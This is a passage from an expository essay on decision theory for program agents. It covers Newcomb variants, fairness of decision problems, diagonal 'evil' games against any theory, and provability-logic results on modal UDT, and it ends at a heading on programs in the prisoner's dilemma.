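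Suppose the predictor is going to put X dollars in box B. The agent has time to simulate her, so it will find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000. It would take one box only if it also found a proof that one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000. If it then took one box, its system would have proved both that it gets X and that it gets more than X + 1,000. The predictor's extra axiom rules out this contradiction, so she concludes that the agent will two-box. Her proof is short because she doesn't have to run the agent.

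Several readers thought the case was badly set up. One asked what the predictor does if she finds no proof either way. Another thought her extra axiom was an unfair advantage, since the agent can't have a matching axiom about her without making both systems inconsistent. About four years later, the forum writer orthonormal noted in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* that the agent doesn't know the predictor's system is consistent either, so one could argue that two-boxing is right here. He still found it worrying that the agent can prove one-boxing pays nothing and can't prove it pays a million.

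Another reader thought the story contradicted itself, since the predictor responds to the agent's choice while the agent treats her behaviour as the same whatever it chooses. But the prediction is fixed only in the agent's reasoning, once the agent has computed it, and an agent built differently would have computed a different one. Vladimir Nesov, another regular in these discussions, suggested that the agent might do better to decide quickly, before simulating anything, so that the predictor has a chance to follow its reasoning. Slepnev liked the idea but didn't know how to formalize it in general.

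It is easy to see how source code gets into this problem if we let three programs play:

| Program | What the predictor can work out | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B, in one line of code | It will one-box | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates her, then takes whatever pays more | It will two-box | $1,000 |
| Takes only box B, after a calculation too long for her to follow | Nothing | $1,000,000 or $0, depending on what she does when unsure |

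The one-line program and the long-winded one have the same policy, but if the predictor leaves the box empty whenever she is unsure, the one-line program gets a million dollars and the long-winded one gets nothing. The problem is therefore unfair in the technical sense. Slepnev thought it still seemed fair "in a certain sense", because a stupid agent that always one-boxes gets its reward and one that always two-boxes doesn't. He wanted a theory that could handle both problems like this and decision-determined ones, and admitted that nobody had yet defined the wider class.

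### Worlds, strategies and theories

The commenter who proposed the rules thought the whole difficulty came from mixing up decision theories with strategies. Programmers avoid this kind of confusion with types, which specify what sort of thing a function accepts and what sort of thing it returns. The proposal has four:

- A strategy takes an observation and returns a decision.
- A world takes a strategy and returns an outcome.
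- A preference takes two outcomes and returns which is better.
- A decision theory takes a world and a preference and returns a strategy.

The decision theory receives the text of the world program and can analyze it without restriction. The world program receives a strategy, which it can call with an observation any number of times, but it can't see how the strategy computes its answers or inspect the theory that produced it.

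Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor fits easily:

```
def newcomb(strategy):
    predicted = strategy("two boxes")
    box_b = 1000000 if predicted == "one-box" else 0
    chosen = strategy("two boxes")
    return box_b if chosen == "one-box" else box_b + 1000
```

The first call is the prediction, and the second is the choice. A one-boxing strategy gets 1,000,000 and a two-boxing strategy gets 1,000. Drescher's transparent boxes fitted awkwardly into the 2010 definition of a decision-determined problem, but they are easy to express here because the predictor calls the strategy with the observation "box B is full", whether or not the agent will ever see a full box.

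The prime problem gets stuck on its first line:

```
def prime(strategy):
    return 1 if is_prime(???) else 0
```

Nothing can go in place of the question marks, because the world can call the strategy but can't see its text.

Slepnev wrote his worlds differently. They took no input at all, and the agent's program sat inside as a subroutine, because agents live in the world. A world like that has the agent's text to hand:

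```
def world():
    return 1 if is_prime(as_number(AGENT_SOURCE)) else 0
```

The proposer told Slepnev that his notation was very wrong, because it gave up the distinction between a question, its answer, and the procedure for finding the answer. It also let in stupid problems, such as "you get a dollar iff the source code to your decision theory is prime" (*iff* means "if and only if"), which the proposer didn't count as a decision theory problem at all. The example comes from this objection.

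"Agent simulates predictor" doesn't fit the types either. Drescher's predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and reasons from there, but a typed world has no access to the agent's decision theory. Its predictor can only call the strategy, so the prediction is always right and the problem becomes the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The proposer concluded that Drescher's case was ill-posed, and argued that if worlds had access to theories, anyone could take any decision theory, however ridiculous, and construct a problem that only that theory can win.

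### A chance to rewrite yourself

The proposer also offered a second test for whether a problem is well-posed. Suppose an agent reads the problem and gets a chance to rewrite itself before the world program starts. The problem is well-posed if adding this chance wouldn't change the problem. The proposer claimed that exactly the problems that fit the types pass this test, and that the others were "neither fair nor solvable in principle nor interesting."

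In the prime problem, the agent can now keep changing its own comments until its number is prime, and then collect the dollar. In the alphabet case, it can rewrite itself to follow the alphabetical rule for as long as the game lasts. In Drescher's case, it can delete most of itself and keep the line "take only box B".

In the typed version of Newcomb's problem, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because its decision theory can already return any strategy that a rewrite could give it.

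A two-boxer should be suspicious of this. In the typed version, the decision theory outputs its strategy before the world program runs, so the choice comes before the prediction, whereas Nozick's player chooses after it. This difference matters a great deal under CDT. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent who is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, with payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Under CDT, the agent should rewrite itself into a cooperator before the copying, because the copy will then be a cooperator too. After the copying, it has no reason to do so, since changing itself can no longer affect the copy. So a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem would value a chance to rewrite itself if that chance came early enough.

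The test therefore has to be about how payoffs depend on strategies, not how well a particular theory does. Read that way, it works, but it also assumes that the thing to evaluate is a strategy chosen in advance, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree mostly about that assumption.

### Agents who live in the world

Slepnev agreed that one can't control arbitrary world programs, but pointed out that the real world resembles his notation more than the typed one. A human mind runs inside the same universe it is trying to influence, and physics allows other parts of that universe to respond to how the mind works. Payoffs can depend on an agent's source code even without a mind reader. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat in a setting where some actions take more computation than others. Similarly, two chess programs can play identical moves while only one of them drains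 the battery, and a designer who ignored this because the problem wasn't fair would have a robot that stopped mid-game.

The typed scheme's main critic in the thread went further, arguing that whoever builds an agent settles how it will do in every situation it might meet, whether fair, unfair, plausible or ridiculous. The agent doesn't choose which of these it gets, so on this view it is wrong to ask which problems we are allowed to give it. Only the agent's preferences can excuse it from considering something, and if it cares about the outcome, it has to care about anything the outcome depends on.

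This is a good argument about building agents but a weaker one about comparing theories, because the critic's principle gives no way to discount a loss to the enemy of theory Q. An engineer who expects to meet that predictor should avoid theory Q, but this doesn't show whether theory Q gives good advice.

The critic had another objection, which applies even to someone who accepts the types. A world can follow the rules and still contain the agent:

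```
def disguised(strategy):
    predicted = f7("two boxes")
    box_b = 1000000 if predicted == "one-box" else 0
    chosen = strategy("two boxes")
    return box_b if chosen == "one-box" else box_b + 1000
```

Here `f7` is the agent's own code, copied into the world with all its names changed. An agent that reads this program as a function of `strategy` will two-box, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever `f7` returns. But then `f7` two-boxes as well, box B is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If it had recognized `f7` as its own code and taken one box, it would have got $1 million.

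The proposer first replied that a properly written world can't refer to anything it doesn't define, and that a compiler will reject any world that does. But `disguised` includes a full definition of `f7`, so a compiler would accept it. The critic then asked what would happen if someone scrambled the copy, ran it on simulated hardware inside a browser inside another simulated computer, and surrounded it with a planet and a few billion people. Soares and Fallenstein see the same obstacle for UDT, which has to identify where in the world its own algorithm is running. They ask how it could recognize a copy written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured.

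The proposer's better reply was that a strategy is a response to a world, so whoever writes the world can't copy into it a strategy that doesn't exist yet. If the story involves copying, the world program has to include the rules for copying, or the supposed copy is just an unrelated agent. The critic answered that whoever writes the world needs only the agent's code, which already exists and can be copied by anyone. Running that code on the finished world produces the strategy, and the hidden copy produces the same one.

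Even allowing only worlds that obviously contain no copy of the agent, such as a printed table with a payoff for each strategy, isn't safe, because whoever filled in the table may have consulted a copy. More broadly, the critic objected that the types require someone to have already worked out how outcomes depend on the agent. UDT was meant to solve that problem, starting from a world where those dependencies aren't labelled.

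The proposer thought the two notations were equivalent, so that results in one could be translated into the other, but that the typed notation made incomplete problems easier to notice. The two of them gave up at about this point to wait for a longer write-up.

In *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, jaek (2019) suggested a much stricter position, doubting that any problem is fair if other agents have access to the agent's source code or to copies of it. jaek suspected that this view was heresy on the forum. It would rule out the hidden copy, along with any Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads or runs the agent, as forum writers usually suppose she does.

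### A legitimate problem with nothing to decide

One reply in the 2011 thread was that nothing is wrong with the prime problem. Every action leads to the same outcome, so a decision theory can correctly imply that it doesn't matter what the agent does. Plenty of legitimate problems are like that, including the choice between two identical cans of soup.

The same reply included a variant in which the choice matters slightly, because jumping on the right foot perhaps makes it a little more likely that the "Dark Lords of the Matrix", who wrote the agent's code, made it prime. Suppose that 51% of agents with prime code jump on the right foot, compared with 50% of agents with composite code, and that the rest jump on the left. For a program of 10,000 binary digits, the prior chance that the code is prime is about 1 in 6,931. By Bayes' theorem, the chance becomes about 1 in 6,795 if the agent jumps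 on the right foot and about 1 in 7,072 if the agent jumps on the left. With a dollar at stake, EDT favours the right foot by about six ten-thousandths of a cent.

CDT is indifferent between the feet, since jumping can't change code that already exists. UDT's recommendation depends on why right-footed agents more often have prime source code. If the Dark Lords predict which foot an agent will use, and then pick the comments in its code so that right-footed agents are more often prime, the choice controls the chance of a prize. The code then plays the role of box B in a weak version of Newcomb's problem. If the Dark Lords just happen to like both prime numbers and right-footed agents, the jump is only a symptom of who wrote the code, as Joe's choice of career was a symptom of who his father was.

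So decision theories can handle the prime problem, and they even give different answers to some versions of it. This doesn't resolve the proposer's worry about problems that only one theory can win, because that worry comes from comparing different agents. The apple-lover in the alphabet case also has nothing to decide, since she gets the same payoff whichever fruit she picks, but she still ends up poorer than an agent who follows the alphabetical rule. Anyone who compares theories by their payoffs has to decide whether that difference counts.

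### Is it fair to simulate your predictor?

In a 2019 post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page, Chris Leong asked whether Drescher's problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares had already defended Newcomb's problem by arguing that the predictor responds only to the agent's decision, not to how the agent reaches it. That defence didn't seem to work for Drescher's problem, where how the agent reaches its decision does matter. A weak predictor can foresee the choices of simple programs but may get complicated ones wrong.

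One person who replied to him proposed calling a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. Drescher's problem meets this standard because it simplifies a real difficulty in bargaining, where a player who visibly can't respond to the other side often gets the better deal. The game with the numbers from 0 to 10 is the clearest example. But this standard doesn't exclude every payoff that depends on source code. Draining a battery is a real problem for an agent, for example, and a payoff that depends on how much computing the agent does still depends on its source code.

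Another person had defined three more or less equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player game trees, formulas in a logic of provability, and programs with access to an oracle that can tell whether any computation will halt. Drescher's problem didn't translate into any of them, because it depends on one side having less computing power than the other, and an oracle removes that difference. The same person had not found a satisfactory class of fair problems made of programs without oracles.

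The most interesting defence replaced the single game with a long series. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them by finding patterns. In each round, it has access to the results of all earlier rounds. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor will eventually learn to expect it, whatever the agent's source code, so in the long run only the policy matters. This makes the problem fairer because the predictor learns from the agent's track record instead of its code. However, the argument barely applies to a first round. It also requires the agent to cooperate to some extent, since the agent is the stronger party and could calculate each prediction and do the opposite.

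### Can anyone enforce the types?

A compiler can enforce the typed scheme when worlds are written in a language with no command for reading a strategy's text. When a world is already written in an ordinary language, as a program that takes an agent's full source code and returns a payoff, it is harder to tell whether the payoff depends only on the agent's policy.

No program can answer that question correctly in every case. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, about properties that depend on what a program computes and not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can always tell from the source code which ones have it. "Gives equal pay to agents with equal policies" is such a property. The source-reading version of Newcomb's problem has it, and the prime problem doesn't.

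An extreme example of the problem uses Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted in nearly three centuries. A program P tests the even numbers in order and stops if it finds an exception. The world counts the characters in the agent's code and runs P for that many steps. It pays the agent a dollar if P has stopped by then and the agent's code has an even number of characters. Otherwise it pays nothing.

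If Goldbach's conjecture is true, P never stops, no agent gets a dollar, and the world is fair. If the conjecture is false, an agent with long enough source code can win or lose a dollar by adding a space to it. Proving that this world is fair would therefore also prove Goldbach's conjecture.

A checker could still handle some cases. The forum post *Decision Theories* points out that since no program can deduce the output of every other program, a well-written one should answer "Unknown" when it can't work out the output. A cautious checker could do likewise. It would approve any world that only calls the strategy, since two programs that always give the same answers get the same result in such a world, and it would answer "Unknown" for the rest. It would therefore fail to approve some fair problems, such as a Newcomb's problem whose predictor reads the agent's code but uses it only to learn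 what the agent will do.

A theorem that Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved in the late 1950s suggests that keeping source code out by types loses little. Suppose a world reads the source code of agents whose programs always halt. If it always returns a payoff for such an agent, and gives the same payoff to any two of them with the same policy, then some other program computes exactly the same payoffs without seeing any source code. That program uses only the agent's actions on a finite number of observations.

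The theorem is obvious if there are only finitely many possible observations, because the program can ask about all of them. It matters when there are infinitely many, for instance when an observation can be any string of text. Suppose a world is meant to pay a dollar to exactly those agents who would press the left button whatever they saw. No finite number of questions can establish that an agent would always do so. Reading the source code can establish it for some agents, but by the theorem no program can get the answer right for every agent that always halts, so no world could compute this payoff.

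The proof builds an agent to catch the world cheating. Suppose a world W pays an agent A five dollars. Suppose also that, however many observations we check, there is some lookup table that matches A on all of them and gets a different amount. (A lookup table here is an agent with a finite list of responses, which presses left for anything not on its list.) Now write an agent T that has access to its own source code, which is a standard trick. When T sees the observation numbered n, it runs W on its own code for n steps, and for as long as that run is unfinished it does what A would do. There are three ways this can go:

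- The run never finishes. Then T copies A forever, so it always halts, and W has failed to pay it.
- The run finishes with some amount other than five dollars. T goes on copying A, so it has A's policy and different pay.
- The run finishes with five dollars at step m. T then searches for a lookup table that matches A on the first m observations and gets a different amount, and copies that table from then on. So T has the table's policy and different pay.

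Each of these violates W's guarantee for always-halting agents. So after some finite number of observations, every lookup table that still matches A must get five dollars, as A does. With some more work, the same idea covers agents that aren't lookup tables and yields a program that can detect when it has made enough observations.

For agents that always halt, then, a typed world can reproduce the payoffs of any fair world that a computer could run, although the theorem sets no limit on how many times the typed world may have to query the agent. Drescher's predictor isn't a counterexample, because her world is unfair: she pays the one-line program and the long-winded one differently.

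Neither theorem rules out the hidden copy. The program `disguised` never reads the strategy's text, and it gives the same payoff to any two strategies that give the same answers, so it satisfies the types and the technical definition of a fair problem. But the agent's choice enters through the hidden copy, `f7`, as well as through the strategy the program receives. Detecting this requires establishing that `f7` behaves as the agent does on every observation, and by Rice's theorem no program can do that in general either.

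## Problems that pass the rule and still defeat a chosen theory, 2012 to 2015

In 2012 the forum writer drnickbone published a game that works much like `disguised`, except that the predictor tells the player whose code she has run. The inventors of TDT and related theories wanted these theories to beat CDT whenever somebody can predict the player. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone argued that they sometimes do worse than CDT on problems at least as fair as Newcomb's.

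The game uses Newcomb's two boxes. Before the player arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same game. She puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only that box, and leaves it empty if the agent takes both. Box A always holds $1,000. The predictor explains the setup to the player but doesn't reveal what the simulated agent did.

A TDT player reasons as in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent runs the same decision procedure, so it must have decided whatever the player now decides. Taking one box therefore yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the player takes one. A CDT player can work out that the simulated agent takes one box and that box B is therefore full, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT player does the same, because once he has worked out what TDT recommends, his own choice gives him no further evidence about the simulation.

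The gap can be much larger than $1,000. If box A held $999,000, the TDT player would still take only box B, and the CDT player would leave with $1,999,000.

A commenter then brought in TDT-prime, which is TDT with a change that ought not to matter, such as an extra comment in the code. What it earns depends on whether it regards the simulated agent as a copy of itself:

| Player | Takes | Gets |
|---|---|---|
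| TDT | box B | $1,000,000 |
| TDT-prime, if it regards the simulated agent as itself | box B | $1,000,000 |
| TDT-prime, if it regards the simulated agent as someone else | both | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | both | $1,001,000 |

In the simulation game, players who take the same boxes get the same money. The extra comment may change what TDT-prime chooses, but not what either choice pays. The predictor never examines the player, so she could fill the boxes before knowing who will play. For contrast, drnickbone describes a plainly unfair game, in which the enemy of theory Q targets TDT.

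Read literally, Yudkowsky's 2010 definitions make this game not just decision-determined but action-determined, since the only fact about the player that affects the outcome is which boxes the player takes. That is odd for a game built around one particular theory. Some readers still thought the game unfair, because TDT players don't face the same problem as everyone else. A CDT player knows it isn't the simulated agent, while a TDT player doesn't know whether it is, and this difference comes from the theory the player runs rather than anything it decides. Another participant agreed that this was unfair and said that Yudkowsky's definition didn't capture it.

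### Proving that you are not the simulation

A follow-up post, *Sneaky strategies for TDT*, considers whether TDT players can get around the problem by taking both boxes if they can prove that they aren't the simulated agent, and one box otherwise. If the predictor publishes the code she simulated, every TDT program except an exact copy will find some difference and take both boxes.

This rule could cause trouble in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a comment that contains their names. If each decides that the other is a different program, they may betray each other. One reader thought they could avoid this because each sees a program identical to itself except for a comment, so their situations match and they will make the same choice. In the box game, if the predictor simulated Alice, she faces a simulation exactly like herself, while Bob faces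 one that differs from him by a comment. Their situations don't match, so Bob can take both boxes without implying that Alice did.

Identical programs can do different things if they face different problems, just as identical calculators give different answers to different sums. This answers the objection that Bob sees the same code both times and shouldn't call it identical to his own only when that suits him.

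The rule helps Bob but not Alice. The exact program that the predictor simulated still earns $1,000 less than Bob does, and the predictor could have simulated any TDT program. The rule also fails if the predictor says only that the simulated program was a TDT program picked at random, because no TDT player can then prove that its own program wasn't the one simulated.

She doesn't have to single out TDT. Suppose she tosses a coin, and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. Box B is full only after tails. A TDT player takes one box and expects $500,000, while a CDT player takes both and expects $501,000, even though the two kinds of agent were equally likely to be simulated.

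A commenter replied that CDT was the one making the mistake here. This table shows what the followers of a theory can expect:

| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Your theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Your theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory's followers get $499,000 more if their theory takes one box, whatever the other theory does. CDT's followers get $501,000 only because TDT takes one box, and they would get $1 million if CDT did too. A defender of CDT will answer that this is the wrong table for a player to use, since nothing she does now can change what a simulated agent did yesterday.

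drnickbone also considered a spiteful version of TDT that takes both boxes in the original game. Box B would then be empty for everyone, so TDT players would give up $999,000 each to stop CDT players from getting ahead of them. A reader pointed out that even this wouldn't guarantee that TDT never loses, because a predictor can always simulate you and put the money wherever you don't choose.

### A losing game for any theory

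That reply works as a general recipe. Pick any theory T, and write a game with two buttons that pays $1 for pressing the button T would press in this game and $100 for pressing the other one:

```
def evil(strategy):
    t_button = choice_of_T(evil)
    return 1 if strategy("two buttons") == t_button else 100
```

If T presses left, left pays $1 and right pays $100. If T presses right, the amounts are swapped. In both cases a follower of T gets $1, and a simple program that always presses the other button gets $100. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can include every infinite string of digits. Cantor built a string that differs from the first string on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

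The three four-digit programs from the prime case show how this game differs from the prime game. Suppose that program 1009 carries out T:

| Program | Button it presses | Pay in the prime game | Pay in the evil game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1009 (carries out T) | left | $1 | $1 |
| 1011 | left | $0 | $1 |
| 1013 | right | $1 | $100 |

Programs 1009 and 1011 press the same button, so they get the same pay in the evil game. As in Newcomb's problem, rewriting the comments in the three files wouldn't change anyone's pay, because the world program has its own copy of T and the only thing it takes from the players is which button they press. Logicians call a property extensional if it depends on what something does and not on how it is written. The evil game is extensional, unlike the prime game.

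Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a version with boxes. The player may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if T permits taking it, and otherwise it contains $2,000. There are three possibilities:

- T permits only the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
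- T permits only the opaque box. Its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- T permits either. The opaque box is empty, so a follower of T may end up with nothing, while a theory that insists on the transparent box always gets its followers $1,000.

The two-boxer's usual defence, Rachel's claim that Irene had better options than she did, doesn't work here because everyone has the same two boxes with the same contents. The predictor also needs no far-fetched powers. Whoever fills the boxes only has to work out what T recommends, and T's followers presumably have to be able to do that anyway.

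Skalse considers several replies. One could exclude the game as unfair, but it isn't obvious what principle would justify this, because the game doesn't directly reward or punish anyone for their theory. One could also argue that T's followers and their rivals face different problems, since they have different beliefs about what their choices reveal about the opaque box. But then CDT and EDT players who know their own theories would also face different problems in Newcomb's case, because each could foresee their own choice and infer what was in box B.

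Or one could say that T is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. This seems reasonable, but someone who follows a rival theory, takes the opaque box and finds $2,000 in it hasn't made a mistake either. The right choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that followers of different theories face different problems after all.

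A theory might also try to avoid the problem by randomizing. If T tosses a coin that nobody can foresee, it could press any of the buttons. Another of drnickbone's 2012 games covers this case. The player must take exactly one of ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. The predictor simulates a TDT agent many times and puts the money in the box it is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number in a tie. TDT's best response is to take each box with a probability of 10%. The money then goes in box 1, and a TDT player has a 10% chance of getting it. Everyone else can work this out and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, the TDT player's chance would be one in a thousand.

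TDT players can do better if the predictor keeps the simulated code secret. *Sneaky strategies for TDT* describes a scheme in which each TDT program scrambles its own source code to get a number, either 1 or 2, and always takes the box with that number. If the simulated program gets 1, the other nine boxes tie and the money goes in box 2. If it gets 2, the money goes in box 1. About half of all TDT programs get a different number from the simulated one, and they win. A CDT player can't tell which box to take, so it also has a 50% chance. The scheme stops working if the predictor reveals the simulated code to both the player and the simulated agent.

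### The argument as a theorem

The program `evil` has a gap because it depends on what T would do in `evil` itself. If T runs the game to find out, the game runs T, which runs the game again, and no agent ever presses a button. In late 2014 Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on the 2015 paper, filled this gap with provability logic, which lets agents prove things about the world instead of running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had used the same logic for programs that read each other's code.

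Provability logic is about what Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove. The formula □X means "PA proves X", which PA can express because proofs, like programs, can be written as numbers. Fallenstein's argument relies on a theorem about sentences that refer to themselves. If a definition mentions the sentence it defines only inside boxes, exactly one sentence fits it, apart from equivalent wordings. No sentence fits a definition like "this sentence is false", which mentions the sentence outside any box.

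In Fallenstein's setup, a decision problem has one formula for each outcome, which is true when the agent gets that outcome. A decision theory has one formula for each action, which is true when the agent takes that action. The theory's formulas may mention outcomes only inside boxes, so the agent can act on what PA proves about an outcome but can't run the world to see what happens. This restriction lets the theorem about self-reference apply, so every theory yields a definite action in every problem.

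A problem is provably extensional if the logic proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. If P(a) is the outcome for an agent whose action is a, this says:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

These formulas can't refer to source code, so the prime game doesn't arise here. They can refer to what an agent does and to what PA proves it does, which is enough to make some problems unfair. Suppose a game pays $1 if PA proves that the player presses left. One player always presses left. Another presses left if PA is consistent and right if it isn't. PA is consistent, so both press left. But PA can't prove this about the second player, because it would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do. Only the first player gets the dollar, so the game isn't extensional.

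Fallenstein's version of the diagonal argument starts with any theory T and has three steps:

1. Write a template F(a, b) that gives the best outcome if a and b are different actions, and the second-best outcome if they are the same.
2. Work out what T does if its own action goes in both places. By the theorem about self-reference there is a definite answer, which we can call B.
3. Fix B in the second place. The problem is now P(a) = F(a, B).

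An agent that runs T in this problem takes action B, because substituting B for the first argument gives F(B, B), which we solved in step 2. The agent gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes some other action gets the best one. The player's action appears in P only outside box operators, so the logic can easily prove that agents who act alike get the same outcome, which makes P provably extensional. Since T could be any theory of this kind, no such theory is optimal on every provably extensional problem.

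### Adding the missing facts

Vladimir Slepnev had already written a version of UDT, known as modal UDT, in this logic. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, checking each action in order for each outcome. It takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome." If it finds no such proof, it takes the first action on its list.

Suppose modal UDT plays its own evil game, with left as the first action. PA can prove that modal UDT always presses the same button as its simulated copy, so a proof that pressing left pays $100 would also prove that modal UDT doesn't press left. But if modal UDT found this proof, it would press left, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and for the same reason there is no proof that pressing right pays $100. Modal UDT moves on to the next outcome, proves that pressing left pays $1, and presses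 left.

The day after publishing the negative result, Fallenstein posted a positive one. In an extensional problem, each action leads to one outcome, whoever takes it. We can write the full list of actions and their outcomes as a single true sentence, φ, and add it to PA as an axiom. If modal UDT looks for proofs in PA + φ, it does as well as any agent can on that problem. It can prove which outcome each action leads to, and because its axioms are true, it can't prove anything false that would make it choose a worse action.

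In the evil game above, φ is the statement that left pays $1 and right pays $100. Modal UDT with φ as an axiom presses right and gets $100. The game contains a copy of modal UDT without φ, so it isn't designed to defeat the version with φ. A different evil game defeats that version, and some further version can win that game. For every provably extensional problem, there is a version of modal UDT that is optimal on it, but no single version is optimal on all of them.

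*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger theorem, which Paul Christiano had suggested. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory if modal UDT can prove what the rival does there and what the rival gets. According to a comment on the post, nobody has to write special axioms for each problem. One can start with the axiom that PA is consistent, then add that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and continue through a series of stronger statements as needed. In the evil game, the second axiom is enough for modal UDT to work out that its simulated copy pressed left.

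One reader thought the evil games relied on a computational trick, because the winner does better by working out what T does and then thinking a little further. The reader suggested that it might be fairer to tell UDT what its rival chooses and ask it to do as well, but soon noticed that UDT also fails this standard in drnickbone's box game if the predictor simulates a UDT agent and gives it the same hint. UDT still takes one box when told that the CDT player takes both, because taking both would mean that the simulated agent had done so too and that box B was empty.

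For the theorem to guarantee that UDT matches the CDT player's payoff, UDT would also have to prove that the CDT player gets $1,001,000. It can't prove this from true axioms, because the proof would lead both UDT and its simulated copy to take both boxes, and then the CDT player would get only $1,000.

### What happened to Gloria's guarantee

Gloria, the agent who can't expect to do worse than any rival on a decision-determined problem, started with a map from decisions to outcomes. Fallenstein's φ states this map as an axiom. In the evil game against her own theory, any map we give her turns out to be false. If we tell her that left pays $1 and right pays $100, she presses right. But the simulated Gloria had the same map and also pressed right, so right pays $1. If we tell her the opposite, she presses left, and left pays $1.

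Her guarantee still holds for any agent who has the right map. The evil games show that for every theory there is an extensional problem in which its followers can't use such a map, though an outsider can.

These problems also separate two ways of judging an agent that are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky's 2010 test is whether the same agent would have done better by deciding differently. A follower of T who had pressed the other button in the evil game would still have got $1, because the simulated T would have pressed it too, so by this test the loss doesn't count against T. The other way is to compare T's follower with a different agent in the same room, who gets $100 by pressing the other button. Fallenstein later called the first comparison a logical counterfactual and the second a physical one.

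In drnickbone's box game, a TDT player can say that taking both boxes would have left it with $1,000, so it chose the best option it had. Rachel said much the same about the thousand dollars she took from the psychologist. *Problematic Problems for TDT* acknowledges that the tempting accusation, that the predictor rewards irrationality, is the one defenders of CDT make about Newcomb's problem. The TDT player can reply that Rachel would have been rich if her theory had chosen differently, whereas TDT could not have done better in the box game by choosing differently. This reply assumes that the earlier prediction varies with the choice, which Rachel never accepted.

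### When the world predicts the agent instead of running it

The optimality result covers worlds that run the agent and base the payoff on what it does. Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem is one of these, since it runs the agent once to fill box B and again to see which boxes it takes. If a predictor instead looks for a proof of what the agent will do, the agent's action appears inside a provability operator in the problem's formulas, and the optimality proof no longer works.

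Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the prisoner's dilemma paper, showed that the result itself can fail in such cases. He used two games with the same two buttons. In the left game, a player wins a prize if and only if PA proves that the player presses left. The right game is the same, except that PA must prove that the player presses right. A program that always presses left wins the left game, and one that always presses right wins the right game. But no theory in Fallenstein's setup can win both by pressing left in one and right in the other.

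The proof starts from the case where PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so every boxed statement in such a theory's formulas would be true in both games, and the theory would press the same button in both. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory presses the same button in both games.

Suppose the theory wins both games. Then PA proves that the theory presses left in one and right in the other, so PA proves that the theory doesn't press the same button in both. It follows that PA proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So the theory can't win both games.

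A person could win both problems by reading a sign on the door, but in this setup a theory's only information about its situation is what PA can prove about the outcomes.

Neither game is extensional, since a player who presses left only if PA is consistent loses the left game despite pressing left. Fallenstein's definition therefore excludes LaVictoire's games but admits the evil ones. It also excludes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills box B if and only if she can prove in PA that the player will take one box. This is an awkward result for a definition of fairness, because a proof is about as good a reason for a prediction as anyone could have.

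A stronger predictor removes this obstacle. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* pointed out that when both games use PA+100 instead of PA, an agent can win both by pressing one button if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. The commenter also conjectured that with N actions and a game for each, a theory can win every game exactly when the predictor uses at least PA+(N − 1).

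But the post shows that a stronger predictor doesn't make modal UDT optimal. It considers a version of modal UDT that moves to a stronger proof system after each failed search, so that the agent can prove that its earlier searches failed. The predictor uses a stronger system than any of these. Pressing right pays $5. Pressing left pays $10, or nothing if the predictor has proved that the player won't press left. A program that always presses left gets $10.

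Modal UDT would press left if it could prove that doing so pays $10. To prove this, it must rule out pressing left even though the predictor has proved that it won't, which could happen only if the predictor's proof system were inconsistent. Modal UDT's own proof system is too weak to prove that the predictor's is consistent, so it presses right and gets $5.

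## Games between programs, and choosing one's own code

Most of the payoffs so far that depend on source code need a predictor with peculiar interests, such as one that offers a prize for prime numbers. Such payoffs can also arise in an ordinary game between programs that can read each other's code, because each program can base its move on how its opponent is written.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

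| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always pays one point more, but two defectors get 1 each instead of 2.

### From Gödel numbers to exact copies

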